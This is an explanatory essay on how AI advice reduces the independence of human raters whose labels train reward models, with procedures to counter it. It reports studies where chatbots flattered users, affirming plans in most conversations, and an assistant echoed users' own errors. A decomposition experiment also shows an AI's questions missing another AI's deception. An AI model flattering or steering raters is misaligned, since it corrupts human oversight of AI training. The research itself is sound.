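An AI can change many people's minds without bringing them closer to agreement, because a pool converges only if the advice pushes everyone in the same direction. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment of the switch case after reading an AI's counterarguments, and about 37 percent did so for the bridge case. If a third of the people on each side of a 60–40 split changed sides, the new split would be 53–47, which is more divided than before.

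Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested advice of that kind by building two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong even if they have good results. The other argued from utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their effect on overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two AIs before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

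In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify it on either theory. This makes it possible to calculate two separate scores for each person:

utilitarian score = share of acts rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

deontological score = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − utilitarian score)

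Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and five of the ten with large ones has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

After the conversations, people who had used the deontological AI scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontology than the other group, and those who had used the utilitarian AI scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on utilitarianism. Two weeks later, with no further contact, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

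The second experiment, with 274 people, added a control group that used no AI. Users of the deontological AI had deontological scores 0.77 standard deviations higher than the control group and utilitarian scores 0.75 lower. The utilitarian AI raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Participants also considered 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological AI, by raising deontological scores, made people less willing to vote for each of the 11, while the utilitarian AI had no such indirect effect. These estimates cover only the indirect effect, so they don't establish that users of the deontological AI opposed the policies more overall.

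Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effects as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Lasting effects make superficial agreement unlikely, but they don't show that the change was moral learning. On the dilemmas where the theories conflict, the two AIs moved people's judgements in opposite directions, so they can't both have brought people closer to the right answers. The same is true of the advice for and against the sacrifice in the trolley experiment.

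*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the difference between reasons and bare verdicts. In the study, 165 people in Russia judged 18 dilemmas. On 12 of them, they heard answers that went against accepted moral norms before giving their own. One group heard these answers on a video call from six people who were secretly working for the experimenters. Two other groups heard them from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI. One of these two groups heard only the answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of reasons.

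The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and the AI that gave only verdicts influenced them significantly less. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave only verdicts. In interviews, some people who had heard only verdicts blamed the AI's odd answers on poor training.

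Participants answered aloud and then filled in a private form. When they heard from a human majority, 56 percent of their spoken answers differed from their private ones, compared with 2.6 percent when an AI gave reasons and 0.8 percent when it gave none. Apparently, people went along with the group in public without agreeing with it, whereas those who followed the AI meant what they said. Letting raters answer in private may therefore do little to limit an AI's influence.

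However, the reasons in this experiment had little substance. A typical one was that an option would save more lives, which participants presumably already knew from the dilemma. The reasons made the AI more persuasive without necessarily giving anyone new information, so the presence of reasons doesn't by itself mean that people who agreed with the AI learned something.

Advice may also have little effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. People who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 offered £25.8 on average, compared with £28.3 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.4 for those who discussed it with nobody. The differences were not statistically significant, but the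 results don't rule out a moderate effect, with the AI lowering donations by as much as £10.

The AI may have had little influence because it mostly agreed with people. It affirmed what they were planning to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.7. The way raters ask may matter just as much. Those who paste in an item and ask for a verdict may all get the same one, while those who first mention their own opinion may hear it repeated. Repeating raters' opinions would not make a pool converge, but it wouldn't correct anyone's mistakes either.

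### When people discuss dilemmas with each other

Human groups also reach moral verdicts that their members would not have reached separately. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) asked people to rate acts that break a moral rule for the greater good. In one scenario, a journalist hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, so that a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs can go ahead. Participants rated the scenarios alone on a seven-point scale, agreed on ratings in small groups, and then rated the scenarios alone again.

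In the first experiment, with 73 people, the groups were more willing than individuals to accept the acts. Afterwards, the members' private ratings returned to their initial level. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021), the doctoral thesis that includes the experiments, concludes that people had consented to verdicts they did not personally accept. The second experiment, with 70 people on video calls, had a less clear result. The average rating was 3.87 at first, 4.11 in the groups and 4.01 afterwards, and the last did not differ significantly from either of the others.

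Keshmirian suggests that groups feel less stress about breaking a rule. Participants reported less stress after the discussion than before it, but they reported even less after the final private ratings, when their acceptance of the acts had, if anything, fallen. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* offers another explanation. It found that groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but were no less sensitive to moral rules.

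A similar shift can occur even when all the participants have the same knowledge. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same AI model discuss dilemmas for six rounds. All six models they tested became more accepting of directly harming one person to help others. A change of verdict after discussion therefore doesn't prove that the participants pooled information.

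Discussion can make people's opinions more extreme or more moderate, and it sometimes changes their private opinions. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 3,288 and 582 people at live events. Participants rated controversial acts, such as an abortion after 20 weeks, from 0 to 10. They then discussed each act for up to two minutes in groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. Average opinion became more extreme in 41.1 percent of the debates and more moderate in 42.5 percent.

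Agreement was most likely when the member with the middle rating was confident and those on either side were not. The middle member also had the most influence on the group's rating. Afterwards, the two outer members' private ratings moved towards each other's first ratings, but only in groups that agreed. The people in these groups may simply have been more open to persuasion from the start.

A group's rating is therefore partly a compromise between its members, and it may differ from their average. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but a group that follows its middle member ends up near 9. An AI that confidently gives every rater the same moderate view might draw them together in much the same way, although nobody in these experiments used one.

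All of this research relies on artificial dilemmas or short debates. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that ordinary people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several are not thinking like utilitarians, and that common-sense moral ideas explain their answers better. People's verdicts did change, but that may not mean anyone adopted a different moral theory.

### Disagreement as information

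If the label should measure the spread of opinion, a developer has to keep the disagreement. There are also reasons to keep it under the other two views of what the label should measure. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), research on annotation has traced disagreement to ambiguous items, different interpretations and different values, as well as to mistakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns safety tests of AI for mental health, argues that experts' ratings differed because the experts held different clinical philosophies. If one expert thinks a chatbot should refer a distressed user to a professional at once and another thinks it should keep the person talking, a score halfway between theirs describes a policy that neither would recommend.

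A majority vote also hides how much raters disagreed about an item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts near the boundary between hate speech and merely offensive language. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. It proposes that reward models have the same problem, but the evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models.

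Keeping the individual votes helps only if there are enough of them. That dataset had three annotators per post, and a 2–1 split could mean that one of them misread it. Three random raters will be unanimous 28 percent of the time if the population is divided 60–40, and will split 27 percent of the time if it is divided 90–10. A developer would need more raters, or repeated answers from the same ones, to distinguish firm differences of opinion from slips.

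Although a model has to give some answer, a developer who knows that opinion is divided can train it to present both sides. Even the Bradley-Terry formula preserves part of this information, since individual votes split 60–40 produce a small reward gap, while training on the majority's choice treats the question as settled. But the gap doesn't show whether the raters were unsure or belonged to two firm camps.

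Giving raters the same AI advice can remove their disagreement before anyone decides whether to keep it. Schroeder and colleagues found far more unanimity on a largely interpretive task among annotators who had seen an AI's suggestions.

### Raters who resemble a public that uses AI

About half of US adults now use AI chatbots. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that people increasingly discuss moral decisions with chatbots and often report following the advice. If the label should measure public opinion, raters who consult an AI may represent the public better than raters who don't. Excluding everyone whose views AI has influenced would make the pool less representative.

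People have always formed moral views with help from parents, priests and newspapers. Survey researchers don't try to remove those influences, but they also don't let interviewers suggest answers. Similarly, a rater who came to accept white lies after months of conversations with a chatbot is reporting their own opinion, but a rater who asks the chatbot about the item they are rating may be reporting the chatbot's.

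Raters who consult AI on the item itself represent the public only if the public would consult AI equally often and with the same mix of models. In the dementia example, 60 percent of unaided raters would approve of the lie. Suppose the AI also approves, and 10 percent of the public would follow its advice. Public approval would then be 64 percent. If 40 percent of raters follow the advice, the pool would report 76 percent, which is further from the public's view than the unaided 60 percent. Using a single AI for the whole pool would cause another mismatch if the public uses several that disagree.

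The reply is also weak if the label is meant to measure moral truth or considered judgment, because a widespread influence can still be a bad one. If the public has adopted one model's mistake, raters who accurately represent the public will pass it on to the next model.

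## Rating procedures that keep judgments independent

Developers can do little about opinions raters formed before starting work, but they control what the rating tool shows, when it shows it, and how they combine the answers. The evidence on these choices comes mostly from research on forecasting and AI-assisted decisions, not on labelling training data.

### Answering before seeing advice

The simplest procedure is to have raters record an answer before they see any advice, as Delphi panels and the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* do. The voting experiments described earlier also suggest that seeing other people's answers does less harm once people have committed to their own. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports field experiments on Estimize, a website that pools forecasts of company earnings. The researchers limited what randomly selected users could see, and the consensus was more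 accurate when the forecasts were independent. Estimize switched to blind entry in November 2015.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure with AI advice in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They showed 86 people pairs of photos and asked whether each pair showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. For some pairs, its verdict appeared next to the photos. For others, people answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The table is derived from the paper's breakdown of the answers.

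| Answers | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 88% | 89% | 74% |
| Final answers, after advice on disagreements | 93% | 96% | 62% |
| Answers with advice next to the photos | 92% | 94% | 72% |

People who had committed to a correct answer kept it 84 percent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them. Yet their final answers depended more on whether the AI was right than those of people who saw the advice from the start (a difference of 33 points, compared with 22). Everyone who had made the same mistake as the AI on their own kept their answer, because they were shown no advice, and others switched to the AI's wrong answer. The figures for wrong advice are uncertain because they come from only nine pairs of photos.

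A developer who pools labels therefore benefits mainly from the record of first answers. The final answers are individually more accurate, but the AI's advice has already influenced them.

Letting raters decide when to ask for advice is not a substitute. In another of Kokje's experiments, people asked for advice on 27 percent of the pairs. They followed it more readily when they had asked for it, and their overall accuracy did not change.

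The AI should not see the rater's first answer either. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people completed a survival-ranking task with an AI assistant. The more wrong items their first rankings contained, the more wrong items the assistant recommended. People did worse in the end when the assistant's advice repeated their own mistakes.

### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

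Once raters have recorded their own answers, the developer need not show them the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested such a procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the same item separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, decides. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the developer pays for the second person only when that vote could change the result.

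Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments. People had diagnosed skin cancer, spotted deepfake videos and predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, among other tasks. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than people who saw AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

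The gain came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in only 34 percent of these cases, while the second person in the tree independently chose the AI's answer in 71 percent of them.

If errors are independent, people are right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the tree's accuracy is

pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

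The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. With the 70 percent raters and 90 percent AI from the follow-the-advisor model, the tree is right 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a single advised rater. It needs a second person on 34 percent of items. The tree is still less accurate than the AI alone because it gives the AI too little weight.

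The comparison with AI advice also favours the tree because it uses 1.2 to 1.5 people per item instead of one. Some of the 4.45 points may come from the extra work rather than independence.

The tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained AI advice, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51 percent of the time on their own, so a second person was almost guessing and could not help settle a disagreement.

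The tree works poorly when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people who saw the AI's advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. Both people have to be right to outvote a wrong AI, but when the first person was right, the second agreed only 47 percent of the time, probably because many items that mislead an AI are also hard for people.

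A hospital might accept this, because the AI in these datasets was right 77 percent of the time and the tree makes fewer mistakes overall. The trade-off is worse if the labels will train a later model. The tree removes many of the raters' individual mistakes, which a reward model would mostly have averaged out anyway, but it keeps more of the AI's mistakes, which may all be in the same direction.

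In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, unaided raters chose the long answer half the time and the AI chose it 70 percent of the time. With the tree, the long answer wins 60 percent of the time. Both people choose it in 25 percent of pairs. They disagree in another 50 percent, and the AI settles those in favor of the long answer 70 percent of the time, which adds 35 percent of all pairs. Raters who followed the AI's advice 40 percent of the time chose the long answer in 58 percent of pairs, so the tree passes on slightly more of the AI's bias than those raters did, even though nobody saw any advice.

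The developer can avoid this by storing each vote separately and training the reward model on the first person's votes. The second person's votes are less suitable because they exist only for items where the first person disagreed with the AI.

The tree also depends on the raters not consulting the same AI on their own. If both people secretly follow the AI 40 percent of the time, they outvote it on only 18 percent of the items it gets wrong, down from 49 percent. But the tree's overall accuracy rises slightly, to 88.8 percent, and only 20 percent of items need a second person, so the procedure would look cheaper and more accurate to the developer.

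Separate judgments can also be combined by counting raters' labels only when the AI is unsure, the method behind the gains in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and counted it as unsure if at most 62 percent of the runs agreed. The procedure therefore needs raters for only 280 of the 1,918 sentences.

Xu and colleagues had less success with a similar method on a wider range of tasks. The method was right on 69.3 percent of items, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone, but the study was far too small to confirm such a difference. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were, and was no better than chance on those about detecting deception. The method also leaves all of the AI's confident mistakes in the labels.

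### Correcting for the AI's extra weight

If raters have already used the advice, a developer may still be able to correct their combined estimate. Suppose ten raters and an AI estimate the same number. All eleven are equally well informed, and their errors are unrelated. The AI's estimate is 80, and the raters' estimates average 100. Each rater then sees the AI's estimate and moves halfway to it.

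For each rater this is the best thing to do, because two equally good estimates deserve equal weight. It halves the rater's expected squared error. But the average of the assisted estimates is 90, which gives the AI as much weight as all ten raters together. The best combination counts everyone once:

(10 × 100 + 80) / 11 = 98.2

If a single unaided rater has an expected squared error of 1, the average of ten unaided raters has an error of 0.1 and the best combination has 0.09. The average of the ten assisted raters has an error of 0.275, nearly three times that of the unaided average, even though the advice made every rater more accurate.

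*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes a correction for this problem. The developer collects each person's estimate before and after the advice, and then moves the assisted average towards or away from the initial average. In the example, with n raters, the right correction is

best estimate = initial average + 2/(n + 1) × (assisted average − initial average)

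which again gives 100 − (2/11) × 10 = 98.2. The correction would go the other way if the AI knew much more than any rater. If it were as well informed as 40 raters, the best estimate would be 84, and the assisted average of 90 would give the AI too little weight.

In three laboratory experiments, the corrected estimate was at least as accurate as the AI, the unassisted crowd and the assisted crowd, and often more accurate. But in an example this simple, a developer could combine the AI's estimate with people's initial estimates and skip the second round. Asking people to revise their estimates is worthwhile if they can tell when the AI has overlooked something.

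The correction is a form of pivoting, a 2019 method for crowds whose members share information. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll asked people for their own estimate and for a guess at everyone else's average estimate. The guesses help separate what people know individually from what they all know.

Suppose the true value is 100 and every rater has seen an AI's estimate of 140. The raters' private information is right on average, and they give it the same weight as the AI's estimate, so their own estimates average 120. When they predict the others' answers, they know that the others also saw 140, but not what private information the others have. Their best guess for the value it suggests is their own estimate, which averages 120. On average, they therefore expect the others to answer 130, halfway between 120 and 140.

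The guesses are closer to the shared estimate than the answers are, so the gap between them shows which way the shared information has pulled the answers. The correction moves the average in the opposite direction:

minimal pivot = own average + (own average − guessed average) = 120 − 10 = 110

neutral pivot = own average + 2 × (own average − guessed average) = 120 − 20 = 100

Rilling (2024) proposed the second version, the neutral pivot, in *Neutral Pivoting*. It is exact here because the raters gave their private information a weight of one half. If they had given it more weight, the neutral pivot would have overshot. Rilling chose a multiple of two because it is the largest whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the simple average in the model with a large crowd.

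Rilling tested both versions on data from twelve experiments, in which people estimated calories and grocery prices, judged biased coins, predicted basketball results and answered trivia questions. The neutral pivot had a lower error than the simple average in all twelve. It reduced error by about 9 percent for calories and 30 percent in one of the coin experiments.

None of these experiments involved AI advice, and pivoting might work less well with it because raters must realise that others have seen the same advice. If each rater thinks nobody else asked the AI, they will guess that the others' average is 120, the same as their own, and the correction will be zero. Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped less when the true value was near either end of the scale, which is a problem for ratings that cluster at the top. Pivoting also needs numbers, so raters who choose between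 two answers would have to give a probability and guess the average probability given by others.

### Using several AIs

A developer can show each rater advice from several AIs, or give different raters different AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied the first arrangement with 348 Japanese-speaking crowd workers. Each worker judged 50 profiles, predicting, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70 percent of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

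People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7 percent with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs was very persuasive. When people had the right answer on the income task and all three AIs were wrong, they kept it only 21 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when one of the AIs agreed with them. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. In the groups with five AIs, one dissenting AI made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two tasks, but when the AIs split three to two, people were no more accurate than before the advice.

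The experiment measured how well individuals decided, not how well their answers would combine. A pool does better when different raters see different AIs. Suppose three AIs are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent errors. If every rater in a very large pool sees all three and follows their majority 40 percent of the time, the pool is wrong whenever at least two AIs are wrong, which happens on 2.8 percent of items. If each third of the pool sees a different AI, 55 percent of the raters are still right when exactly two AIs are wrong, so the pool is wrong only when all three are, on 0.1 percent of items. The improvement would be smaller with real AIs, because their errors are correlated.

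Jain and colleagues gave raters deliberately conflicting advice from the same AI: one complete argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This neither misled raters when the AI's usual verdict was wrong nor helped them when it was right, and they may have ignored both arguments. Xu and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's two most likely answers tended to stick to the first, even when the second was correct. Unless the tool varies the order, a whole pool will lean towards the same suggestion.

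### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters might always defer to an AI if they are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation. The alternative is to give them material they can use to reach their own answer.

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI help. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved raters' overall accuracy on the items where the AI was unsure. Search results alone made no clear difference. Raters relied too much on verdicts with reasoning, even though the tool displayed warnings in several places that its material could be misleading. The quotations stopped helping once raters had more practice, so a developer would have to keep testing whether they help.

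Quotations reduce raters' dependence on the AI but don't remove it. If the AI's search misses the one page that disproves a claim, every rater who relies on that search is likely to miss it too. Running separate searches for different raters might help, but these experiments didn't test that.

An AI can also mislead raters through the questions it asks them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, nine on average, and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, and did not change on the tests of deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the other AI was acting suspiciously. Raters could have answered every question correctly and independently and still missed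 the deception.

Some raters resist bad suggestions better than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked an AI's labels for tables of emissions data. Those with a more negative view of AI were more accurate overall because they corrected more of its mistakes, though they also changed more correct labels. More than half of the annotators did not answer the questions about their attitudes, so the pattern may not hold for them. Hiring only sceptics would also make a pool less representative, which matters when the labels are meant to measure public opinion. Seeing AI mistakes early in the study did not make annotators more careful later.

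### Discussing the reasons

Delphi-style rounds are the most expensive option, and they tend to increase agreement more than accuracy. A developer could use them only for disputed items, but if five independent raters are each right 70 percent of the time, they split three to two on 44 percent of items, all of which would need a second round. Reviewing only disputed items would also miss those on which every rater had copied the same wrong answer, so the developer should add a random sample of unanimous items.

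Besides giving their reasons, raters should say where any facts came from. Five people who got the same figure from one AI could then count as a single source in the summary.

### Detecting raters who copy a chatbot

All these procedures assume that the developer knows when raters see advice. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a way to detect raters who secretly copy an AI's labels, even on multiple-choice tasks. The developer has an AI label the items and then checks whether raters agree with one another more than the AI's labels can explain.

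Suppose an AI has labelled a set of comments toxic, half of them are toxic, and honest raters judge each comment correctly 80 percent of the time. Two honest raters will agree on the same comment 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the developer compares their labels on two different comments, the labels will match only 50 percent of the time. The 18-point difference comes from what the raters noticed in the comments. A rater who copies the AI calls every comment in the set toxic, which matches an honest rater's label 50 percent of the time whether the comments are the same or different. The copier's score, which is the difference between those two rates, is therefore zero.

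Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels, including raters' preferences between AI answers, after replacing some raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the preference data, a real rater scored higher than a cheater about 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent under the best other method. AI labels for half the items were usually enough.

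The method works best if the developer uses the same AI as the copiers. It can also detect people who copy on some items and judge the rest honestly, as in the follow-the-advisor model. But it isn't guaranteed to detect people who form their own opinion and then blend it with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies unrealistic for cheaters, though honest raters who ask a chatbot for a second opinion may blend the two.

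A score like this could also help determine raters' pay. Paying for accuracy helped a little in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, but it rewards copying the AI's labels when the AI is usually right. Paying for information that those labels lack would not reward copying.

### What each procedure addresses

Most of these procedures address only advice that the developer knowingly shows raters on the item.

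| Procedure | Advice shown on the item | Chatbots consulted unasked | Views already shaped by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing advice | Yes, if the developer uses the first answers | No | No |
| Keep human and AI judgments separate | Yes, if the developer also stores them separately | No | No |
| Correct using answers from before the advice | Yes, for numerical estimates | No | No |
| Correct using guesses about others' answers | Partly | Only if raters expect others to have asked the same AI | Only if raters know which views they share |
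| Give different raters different AIs | Partly | No | No |
| Show evidence instead of a verdict | Partly | No | No |
| Discuss reasons in rounds | If someone can spot the mistake | If someone can spot the mistake | If someone can spot the mistake |
| Compare raters' labels with an AI's | Not needed | Yes, for plain copying | No |

Views that raters formed through everyday use of AI are the hardest to deal with, because they are already present in the first answers. A developer could ask raters how often they use chatbots and compare the labels of frequent users with those of people who never use them. It would be a warning sign if the frequent users leaned towards the AI's answers, but the two groups probably also differ in age, education and occupation, so the comparison could not show that AI caused the difference. The developer can at least measure any leaning that the whole pool shares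 on questions with trusted answers, though moral questions may not have such answers.
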